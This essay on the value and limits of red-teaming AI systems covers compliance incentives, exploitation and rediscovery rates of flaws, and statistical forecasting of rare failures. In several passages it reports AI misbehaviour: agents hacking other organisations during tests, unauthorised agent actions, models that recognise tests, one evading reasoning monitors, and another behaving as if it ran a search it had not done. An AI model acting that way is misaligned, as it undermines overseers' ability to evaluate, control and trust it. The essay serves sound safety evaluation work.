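Compliance value is the penalty a company can expect to avoid by testing, which is different from the harm the testing prevents. A developer with a turnover of €2 billion, for example, could face a fine of up to €60 million. If documented testing lowers the yearly chance of that fine from 2% to 0.5%, its compliance value is €900,000, whether or not the testers found a flaw. A weak test with good paperwork could therefore earn the whole amount if the Commission accepted it. A test that spared the public €10 million of harm would have no compliance value if the Commission would never have opened a case.

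The chance of a fine depends partly on the regulator's resources. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Hiring them would raise the compliance value of testing without making any model more dangerous. Compliance value is still related to the value of preventing harm, since graver infringements can bring larger fines and the Commission can examine a model for itself.

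Testing can also create legal risk. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that, in December 2026, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other organisations during tests. The Act exempts research, but lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers these incidents. If it doesn't, a company could be fined over an incident its own testing caused, and compliance value would have to include that possibility.

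A firm may also have a moral duty to test if other people would bear the harm, since the firm's own return doesn't include their losses.

### How much testing a duty requires

Neither kind of duty determines the budget. Article 55 requires testing that reflects the state of the art but doesn't specify how much. The Code comes closer by giving at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. That period has to cover designing the evaluation, correcting its errors, running it and analysing the results. Five testers at $150 an hour would cost $120,000 over 20 eight-hour days, and 20 testers would cost $480,000 over the same period.

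The Code also says that the effort should be proportionate to the risk, so it requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic harm. The estimate can be as rough as "moderate", or a range of percentages and euros. Even a developer that tests only because the law requires it therefore has to estimate the risk, but it doesn't have to produce a return figure.

The release example shows why the estimate matters. Suppose each test costs $250,000 and catches 70% of the remaining flaws. The first test is worth $2.1 million. If it finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 5%, and a second test is worth about $700,000. If the second test also finds nothing, the chance falls to 1.6%, and a third test is worth about $219,000, less than its price, so the firm should stop after two. If the chance of a flaw had started at 20% instead of 15%, the third test would be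 worth about $308,000, and the firm should buy it.

The second team also has to look in new places, because testers who repeat the first team's attacks will mostly miss the same flaws. A break-even calculation is enough, so the firm doesn't need an exact figure. Here, a further test pays for itself if the remaining chance of a flaw is above about 1.8%, though somebody still has to judge whether it is.

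## Does fixing a flaw prevent an incident?

In the release example, a serious flaw that the testers missed was certain to cost the firm $20 million. Most real flaws never cost anyone anything, because no attacker finds them or because attackers have an easier way in. A firm can therefore fix a great many flaws and avoid very few incidents. Anyone who values red-teaming by its findings or fixes needs an estimate that connects them to incidents:

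Incidents avoided = valid findings × share fixed × chance that an attacker would otherwise have exploited each flaw

Suppose the customer-service firm's red team reports 40 valid findings in a year, and engineers fix 75% of them, or 30. The result depends almost entirely on the last term:

| Chance of exploitation per flaw | Incidents avoided by 30 fixes | Value at $8 million each |
|---|---|---|
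| 0.1% | 0.03 | $240,000 |
| 0.13% | 0.04 | $320,000 |
| 0.33% | 0.10 | $800,000 |
| 1.4% | 0.42 | $3.4 million |

At 0.1%, the benefit of the testing falls just short of its $250,000 cost. The second row matches the benefit assumed in the running example. The third row is the most the fixes could achieve in a year, because the firm expected only 0.10 incidents a year without testing. The last row uses the share of publicly recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. That figure would be right only if the fixes prevented every incident the firm could expect for more than four years.

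The chance of exploitation differs by less than a quarter of a percentage point between a programme that loses money and one that prevents every incident. Nobody can measure that chance precisely enough for a single firm to tell the two apart.

### What the 1.4% counts

The 1.4% comes from VulnCheck. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. That was about twice the total for 2025, while the share that attackers exploit held steady.

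VulnCheck counts a flaw as exploited if anyone has used it against any target, but a firm needs to know the chance that an attacker would use it against that firm. Suppose attackers exploit 1.4% of the flaws in a popular product and use each of those flaws against one in 50 of the organisations that run the product. Each organisation then has a 0.028% chance of being attacked through any given flaw, and 30 fixes are worth about $67,000 to it.

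Attackers also concentrate on certain products. Content management systems, the software behind many websites, accounted for a third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Flaws in the firm's own agent would not normally appear in the catalogue, because no other organisation runs that agent. The 1.4% also describes announced flaws. Only the red team and the engineers know about a new finding, so an attacker would first have to discover it.

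The share of published flaws that attackers exploit depends on who does the counting. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that VulnCheck found 422 exploited flaws among the more than 40,000 published in 2025. Google's threat researchers counted 127, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The scoreboard Zero Day Clock shows published and exploited flaws side by side but doesn't calculate the share, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published flaws even if attackers do nothing differently. All these counts leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

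A firm that red-teams with AI might also worry that its tools find flaws attackers would ignore. VulnCheck attributed 1,061 of the vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3% (Poireault, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, 2026). VulnCheck concluded that these flaws were as likely to be exploited as others, but with only 14 cases, the underlying rate could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

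### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Fixing a flaw protects people only if attackers might otherwise have found it. If a product has 1,000 equally findable flaws and people will discover 100 of them during its lifetime, the chance that anyone finds a particular one is 10%. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, that chance is close to zero, and each fix is very unlikely to prevent an incident.

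In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla looked for signs that software flaws were running out. He took 1,391 flaws from a US government index and estimated when each had entered the software. He also examined four operating systems separately, with 39 to 111 flaws each. If the supply were shrinking, people should have found fewer flaws as each system aged, but none of the four showed a statistically significant decline. When he pooled all the data, which exaggerates any decline, he estimated that the stock of undiscovered flaws halved about every two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no decline at all.

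A year later, *Milk or Wine* reached a different conclusion about OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. Ozment and Schechter traced 140 flaws through seven and a half years of source code to find when each first appeared. Reports of flaws already present in the first version they studied fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Their best-fitting model estimated that people had found 67.6% of these old flaws by the end, which implies that about 40 remained. The decline was slow, and half of the old flaws that people found had gone unreported for more than two and a half years.

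Ozment and Schechter had more accurate dates for when flaws entered the software than Rescorla, whose index sometimes listed only the newer versions that a flaw affected. Rescorla knew this but argued that the error should make flaws seem to run out faster, so it does not easily explain why he found no decline. The choice of software may explain more of the difference, since Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers worked hard to remove flaws. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and found that both became more secure.

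Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports can fall because flaws are scarce or because researchers have moved on. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so the number of fixes partly reflects effort.

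Reports of flaws can also fall because the available tools miss the ones that remain. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Rescorla's model assumes that people find flaws in random order. In a mailing list discussion of the argument, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that in his experience people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) agreed that the question was open and needed more study.

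Two studies measured how often different parties find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND report, examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and measured how often outsiders found and disclosed the flaws behind them. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 reports of mostly serious flaws in four software projects. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it, though people seldom report a flaw once a fix is public.

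| Source of the flaws | Period | Share that someone else found |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's private collection | 90 days | 0.87% |
| RAND's private collection | One year | 5.76% |
| RAND's private collection | 14 years | 40% |
| OpenSSL | Until a public fix | 3.5% |
| Chrome | Until a public fix | 10.8% |
| Firefox | Until a public fix | 14.0% |
| Android | Until a public fix | 21.9% |

Across the four projects, the share was 12.7%. Herr and colleagues think this is probably too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw after a fix is released. Records can also be incomplete. In 2014, two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years, but the project credited only one of them.

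RAND's one-year figure may be lower because, as Ablon and Bogart suggest, private exploit developers look for different flaws and use different methods from researchers who publish. The age of the flaws also matters, since one that is safe for 90 days may not stay safe for a decade.

Neither study measures how often an attacker secretly finds a flaw that the firm's testers have also found, which is what the firm most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND data, which show only when flaws became public. A contributor to Openwall's mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) says that when someone else finds the same flaw, the developers get a duplicate report if that person is well-meaning and an attack otherwise.

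The rediscovery rate still helps a firm judge whether its estimate is plausible. The 30 fixes in the example break even if each flaw had about a 0.104% chance of causing the $8 million incident. At RAND's one-year rate, one rediscovery in 55 would have to lead to that incident, while at the 12.7% rate, one in 122 would be enough. Both rates come from software that many skilled people examine, and far fewer may examine a single firm's agent.

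### Duplicate reports from AI tools

AI tools appear to have made rediscovery much more common, at least in popular open-source software. Willison (2026) quotes the Linux maintainer Willy Tarreau, who says reports to the kernel's security list rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day in early 2026. Most of the new reports were correct. The list also began to receive daily duplicates, in which different people reported the same bug. Tarreau says this "never happened before."

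Other projects also report that different people find the same flaw independently. Red Hat engineer Clemens Lang (2026) describes independent groups that used language models and reported the same flaw while its details were still secret. Douglas Bagnall (2026), a developer of Samba, which lets different operating systems share files, estimates that people report "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the Linux kernel's documentation now includes a warning that several researchers using AI often find the same bug on the same day.

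If Samba's rate applied to the firm's findings, only one rediscovery in 320 would have to cause the incident for the testing to break even. But Bagnall's figure is a developer's impression, and he was counting people who report flaws, so it is not directly comparable to the 12.7%. Some of the increase must also come from the number of people now searching.

More duplicates have two opposite effects on the value of a red team. A flaw that three strangers will find this month is more dangerous to leave open, so a quick fix is worth more. But if one of those strangers would have reported it anyway, the red team has only brought the fix forward, as with the Project Glasswing findings that maintainers had already patched. For the customer-service agent, the added danger probably matters more, because outsiders who find a flaw may have no obvious way to report it and no bounty to earn.

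### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

A firm can use duplicate findings among its own testers to estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists use the same method, capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one team finds 30 flaws in the agent and another, working separately, finds 20, with 12 in common.

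1. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 flaws, or 40%.
2. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, its 20 are 40% of the total.
3. The total is therefore 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50.
4. Together the teams found 30 + 20 − 12, or 38 different flaws, so about 12 remain unfound.

Even if the method's assumptions hold, these numbers are so small that the total could be anywhere from 38 to about 61. The larger danger is that both teams look in the same places, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If another 50 flaws are in a part of the agent that neither team examined, the calculation still gives a total of 50.

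Differences in difficulty have the same effect. Suppose the agent has 20 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, and each team has a 75% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team finds 25 flaws, about 12 of which the other team also finds. The estimate is 51, less than half the true total of 120.

The method is particularly risky when both teams use AI. A post on Hacker News quotes OpenAI as saying that its Codex tool independently found patterns matching four of six recorded flaws in dnsmasq, a networking program. By this method, Codex would find about two-thirds of all the flaws in dnsmasq. That estimate holds only if the people who found the six did not use similar tools, which would tend to miss the same flaws. A firm will get a better estimate by pairing an AI search with human specialists, or two quite different tools, and requiring both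 to cover the whole product.

### Attackers who use another flaw

Multiplying the number of fixes by the chance of exploitation assumes that an attacker who cannot use one flaw gives up. An attacker may instead use one of the flaws that remain. Suppose the agent has 50 flaws and engineers fix 30 of them, or 60%. Each attacker searches for a while and has the same independent chance of finding each flaw that is still open:

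| Chance of finding each flaw | Attackers who succeed before the fixes | Attackers who succeed after the fixes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 59% |
| 2% | 64% | 33% | 48% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 88% | 12% |

Fixing 60% of the flaws prevents nearly 60% of successful attacks by people who rarely find any, but very few by skilled and persistent attackers, who will usually find one of the remaining 20 flaws. The same red team can therefore be well worth its cost against casual fraudsters and nearly useless against an intelligence agency. The firm would have to fix almost every flaw to stop persistent attackers, or remove the access that makes the flaws worth exploiting.

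Ablon and Bogart found little overlap between private and public discoveries of flaws, and they offer two explanations. Flaws may be so plentiful that attackers can usually find another, or so hard to find that few people discover the same one. A single fix prevents little in either case, but the firm is much safer if flaws are hard to find. They also conclude that a serious attacker can get an affordable exploit for almost any target. Switching to another flaw still takes time, since the developers they studied took a median of 22 days to turn a newly found flaw into a working exploit.

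Recent counts of attacks also suggest that something other than the supply of flaws limits attackers. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026. That number held steady while the number of published flaws grew fast. If attackers already have more flaws than they can use, removing a few may not slow them down. However, many of the new flaws may be in obscure software that they would never have attacked.

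There is better evidence that fixes stop attackers from using a particular flaw. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a report by the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. The report found that attackers have most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure, and that the flaw becomes less useful as people patch their systems. But it also found that attackers used more previously unknown flaws in 2023 than in 2022, so patching may have pushed some attackers towards newer flaws.

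### Patches that reveal the flaw

A public fix can create attacks that would not otherwise have happened. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what changed, and attack people who have not yet updated. Rescorla built this into his argument. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker would rediscover the flaw, *C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ the harm done while only a few attackers know of it, and *C*ₚᵤᵦ the harm done after everyone knows. Publishing the flaw with its fix reduces total harm only if:

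*p* × (*C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ + *C*ₚᵤᵦ) > *C*ₚᵤᵦ

At RAND's one-year rediscovery rate, secret attacks would have to do more than 16 times as much harm as public ones for disclosure to reduce total harm. At Samba's rate of about a third, they would have to do more than twice as much. More frequent rediscovery therefore weakens Rescorla's case against publishing flaws. Both figures assume that attackers make every rediscovery, as Rescorla did to favour disclosure.

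AI also makes it easier to exploit the flaws that patches reveal, which increases *C*ₚᵤᵦ. Google's researchers think attackers may find it more efficient to use AI to compare software versions and exploit known flaws than to search for new ones. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, describes a bug fix whose implications somebody had explained in a blog post within three hours (The Register, *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*). VulnCheck reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

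Patches cannot be the original cause of all such attacks. In that half-year, VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited 23.43% of the listed flaws on or before the day of publication. For those flaws, withholding the patch would mainly have helped the attackers already exploiting them.

Most of this does not apply to the customer-service agent. The firm runs it on its own servers, so a fix protects every customer at once and gives attackers no patch to study. Rescorla accepted that private fixes might be worthwhile even if public ones were not. The problem still arises if the flaw is in a component that other firms install themselves.

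### Logs of attempts on closed flaws

The most direct evidence would come from watching what attackers do after a fix. After closing a flaw, engineers can leave a detector that records any attempt to exploit it. An attempt that would have worked before the fix is partial evidence of what would have happened without the fix.

The customer-service firm could do this easily for some flaws. If engineers have restricted the agent to sending transcripts only to verified email addresses, for example, the code that enforces the limit can also log every request to send one elsewhere. A flaw fixed by retraining is harder to monitor, because the log shows only that the model refused, and someone has to judge whether the old model would have complied.

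Security researchers already collect similar data with honeypots, decoy systems that record attacks. Zero Day Clock shows that in the first week of September 2026, attackers were still trying flaws first published in 2017, 2018 and 2019. However, a decoy on the open internet receives automated scans that may never reach a particular firm. An attempt may also only check whether a flaw is present. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, reports that attempts on a new WordPress flaw were designed to detect it and carried no working attack.

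The firm therefore has to find out what followed each attempt. Suppose its logs show six attempts on closed flaws in a year. Three were only scans, and one attacker later got in by another route. The fixes prevented at most two incidents, and perhaps fewer if the remaining attackers returned under different accounts. The firm should also record which flaws it announced, because some attempts might have happened only because of the announcement.

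Testers could also log the hours they spend searching each part of the product, to show whether they are finding fewer flaws because they are searching less. Engineers with a backlog could choose at random which of several equally serious, minor flaws to fix first, with detectors on all of them. Comparing losses from the fixed and unfixed flaws would then show how often attackers switched from one to another. Firms should not run this experiment on a flaw that could cause an $8 million incident.

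One firm's logs would still cover too few flaws to answer the question. If the firm watched 30 closed flaws for a year and saw no attempts to exploit them, it could be 95% confident only that the yearly chance of an attempt was below about 10% per flaw. Showing that the chance is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 closed flaws with no attempts in a year, or 30 at each of 100 similar firms.

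## Can tests say how likely a rare, very large loss is?

Every incident in the running example has cost $8 million. Suppose the firm also faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $2 billion loss, for instance because an attacker uses the agent to attack all the firm's customers at once. The expected loss from such an event is $2 million a year, compared with $800,000 from ordinary incidents. If red-teaming halves the chance, it saves an average of $1 million a year, more than three times what it saves on ordinary incidents.

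No record would show this saving. Over 20 years, the firm has a 98% chance of escaping the loss without testing and a 99% chance with it. Peers' records would hardly help, since a comparison would need about 47,000 firm-years in each group to detect the difference. Yet the return on the firm's $250,000 depends mostly on this one unobserved number:

| Yearly chance of the $2 billion loss | Yearly saving if testing halves it | Return, including the $320,000 from ordinary incidents |
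|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0 | 28% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | 428% |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | 4,028% |

The testing has to lower the yearly chance of this loss by only 1 in 8,000 to cover its whole cost. Because the required reduction is so small, a red team can easily abuse the argument by naming a bigger disaster to justify more funding. The firm also has a reason to ignore the argument, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $300 million, its own expected loss from a $2 billion disaster is at most $300,000 a year, and other people bear the remaining $1.7 million.

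### What 10,000 clean tests rule out

If a model fails in each trial with chance *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A service that answers 10 million queries a day could therefore fail about 3,000 times a day and still be consistent with the test. If the customer-service agent receives 10,000 messages a day, it could fail about three times a day.

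A failure with a true rate of 1 in a million has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 trials, although it would occur about ten times a day in the larger service. By Bayes' rule, finding no failures in those trials multiplies the odds that such a flaw exists by 0.99, so it should barely change anyone's estimate. It does rule out common failures, which is useful to know before a release.

The $2 billion loss is much harder to test for. If one message in 1,000 years sets off the disaster, and the system handles 10,000 messages a day, the rate is about 1 in 3.65 billion messages. Showing that the rate is no higher would take about 11 billion trials without a failure. At a tenth of a cent each, the trials would cost $11 million, more than five times the loss's expected annual cost.

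### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the model came to failing. Testers can estimate this by repeating the same request many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Some of that increase may come from errors by the program that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that produced only harmless answers would appear to have produced a harmful one.

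Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, measure the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This takes repeated sampling or, for one specific answer, a calculation from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.
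2. Convert each *p* to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of queries the model will face in use, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods larger than any on record. On this scale, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant proportion. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces a failure once in a million answers (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast continues the pattern:

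| Number of queries | Chance of failure for the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A firm that asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure. Yet the forecast is that a million queries will probably include one that fails in about 6.5% of its answers. This two-point version of the forecast is sensitive to the measured failure rates. If the riskiest query in 1,000 failed once in 20,000 answers instead of once in 10,000, the 6.5% would fall to 2.6%.

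### How far off the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests, written by another model, for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all settings, including test sets as small as 100 queries, the share was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

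Estimating the chance of an event nobody has seen to within a factor of ten is impressive, but an error that size is large for a budget. If the firm's estimate of 1 in 1,000 could be off by that much, the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the return from 4,028% to 68%.

The forecasts may be more useful for deciding how to test. Jones and colleagues used them to choose whether to spend a fixed budget on a cheap attacker model or an expensive one. Their choices were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that succeeded more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the choices were correct 79% of the time.

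*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states the two assumptions the method rests on. The highest scores must keep following the line far beyond the test, and the test must include the kinds of query that cause the worst failures in use. Suppose all 1,000 test messages are in English, but the agent is easy to fool only in a language that one customer in 50,000 uses. The line then describes only the English messages, however carefully the firm fits it.

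Schwarzer and Niekum found such errors with real prompts. They took toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, their forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, was roughly 60 times too low.

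Their remedy is to retrain the model until its worst failures lie closer to the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures less likely. A developer could try this, but the customer-service firm probably couldn't because it rents its model.

### Producing rare failures on purpose

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed to measure each query's risk. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives 100 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely to come from the original model. Each one counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the original model's estimated failure rate is (100 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000.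 Ordinary sampling would need 10,000 answers, on average, to produce one such failure.

In the paper's experiments, the technique matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Harmless rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another. The paper therefore combines its estimates with extreme value theory to predict the risk of untested requests.

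Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of building an unsafe version. They monitor its half-written answers and use more of their samples on those that seem to be heading towards a failure. Both techniques need access to the model's internals. They also produce many failures during the test, which is harmless when the output is text that nobody reads but, as Schwarzer and Niekum warn, may be dangerous when the failures are severe.

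### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has checked forecasts of model misbehaviour against what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. They had an unreleased model write the next reply, and automated graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the model's release, the researchers applied the same graders to real traffic.

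Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the eventual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can reduce. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model, although they were more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

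This is the best available evidence that a developer can predict failure rates before release, but it covers only failures that occur at least several times in a million replies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably not include a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it even once would be about 10%.

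### Attackers and new uses

All these estimates apply to queries that arrive more or less at random, but an attacker chooses which queries to send. Suppose one message in 100 million would make the agent hand over its customers' accounts. At 10,000 messages a day, ordinary customers would send such a message about once every 27 years. An attacker who works out the wording can send it immediately. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt, and they identify adaptive attackers as a problem for later work.

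An attacker who tries many times can also become likely to succeed, even if the model rarely fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide instructions in material it reads, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also warns against overestimating risk from its tests, because many of them consist of deliberately difficult cases and their failure rates do not show how often a model fails in ordinary use.

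The firm's decisions can make an estimate obsolete. If it measures the agent's risk in March and lets the agent issue refunds in June, attackers have a new reason to target the agent and a new way to cause a loss. Replayed conversations from before June would contain few attempts at refund fraud. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that jailbreaks and changes in use can make catastrophic failures much more common.

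A red team can search for the attacker's best query, which random sampling cannot do. But a successful search shows only that a failure is possible, not how likely it is.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from six groups of conventional tests, and misclassified only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The model also raised the possibility of an evaluation without being asked. Its written reasoning mentioned this in 26.8% of cases in tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% in real use.

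Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those. Then only about 100 of 10,000 clean trials show how it behaves in use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3%. If it recognises every test, no number of clean trials sets any limit. Recognition could also make the failure rate look too high, if a model takes a harmful action because it believes nothing in the test is real.

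Newer models show more signs of recognising when they are being tested. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, given how often it recognised the tests, according to the AI news site Transformer. OpenAI's own account of the model added that observing no failures does not establish reliability. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported still more signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The newer model was also better in some tests at evading programs that monitor its reasoning. These findings make a clean result harder to interpret, though they do not establish Mowshowitz's inference that later versions will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course.

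Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. But ordinary conversations rarely contain the situations that could cause a disaster, and when testers construct such situations, models easily recognise them as tests.

### Near misses

Nuclear engineers also have few disasters to learn from, so they study events that could have become disasters. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The reactor was running at 9% power, and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was near full power. The operators did not recognise the leak for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.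 Nobody had clearly warned them of the danger revealed at Davis-Besse.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since estimated how close such events came to damaging a reactor core. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. No accident followed, but the Commission's analysts estimated that this and other faults at the plant had raised the chance of core damage by about 6 in 1,000 over a year, a far more informative measure of the risk than a record of zero accidents.

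The customer-service firm could make a similar estimate:

Yearly chance of disaster ≈ near misses per year × chance that every remaining defence fails

Suppose attackers get the agent to start a mass transfer from customers' accounts twice a year. A transfer limit stops 99 in 100 of these, and a fraud check stops 19 in 20 of the rest. The yearly chance that one gets through is then 2 × 1/100 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000.

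Testers can measure each of these parts. About 300 attempts without a failure would show that the transfer limit fails less than 1% of the time, and about 60 would show that the fraud check fails less than 5% of the time. Testing for the disaster directly would take 11 billion trials. Comparing firms also becomes feasible, because detecting a fall from two near misses a year to one would take about 24 firm-years in each group instead of 47,000.

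The multiplication is valid only if the defences fail independently. If whatever defeats the transfer limit also defeats the fraud check, the chance of disaster is 1 in 50, which is 20 times the estimate. A red team should therefore attack the defences together as well as one at a time. The estimate also omits any route to disaster that the firm has not thought of, because nobody would be counting near misses on it.

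Counts of near misses depend on people reporting them. In US aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them, and receive some protection from penalties. If a firm punished engineers for every near miss, they would report fewer, and the count would fall even if near misses were just as common. Better monitoring would raise the count, as it does with incidents.

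AI developers already have data of this kind. The unauthorised actions in AISI's July tests did no real harm but showed what the agents might do. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra prompted about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The chance of a disaster may not have halved too, because the worst failures may have different causes from the flagged ones. If crude attempts made up half the firm's near misses, but only skilled attackers could get past its remaining defences, blocking the crude attempts would halve the number of near misses without changing the chance of losing $2 billion.
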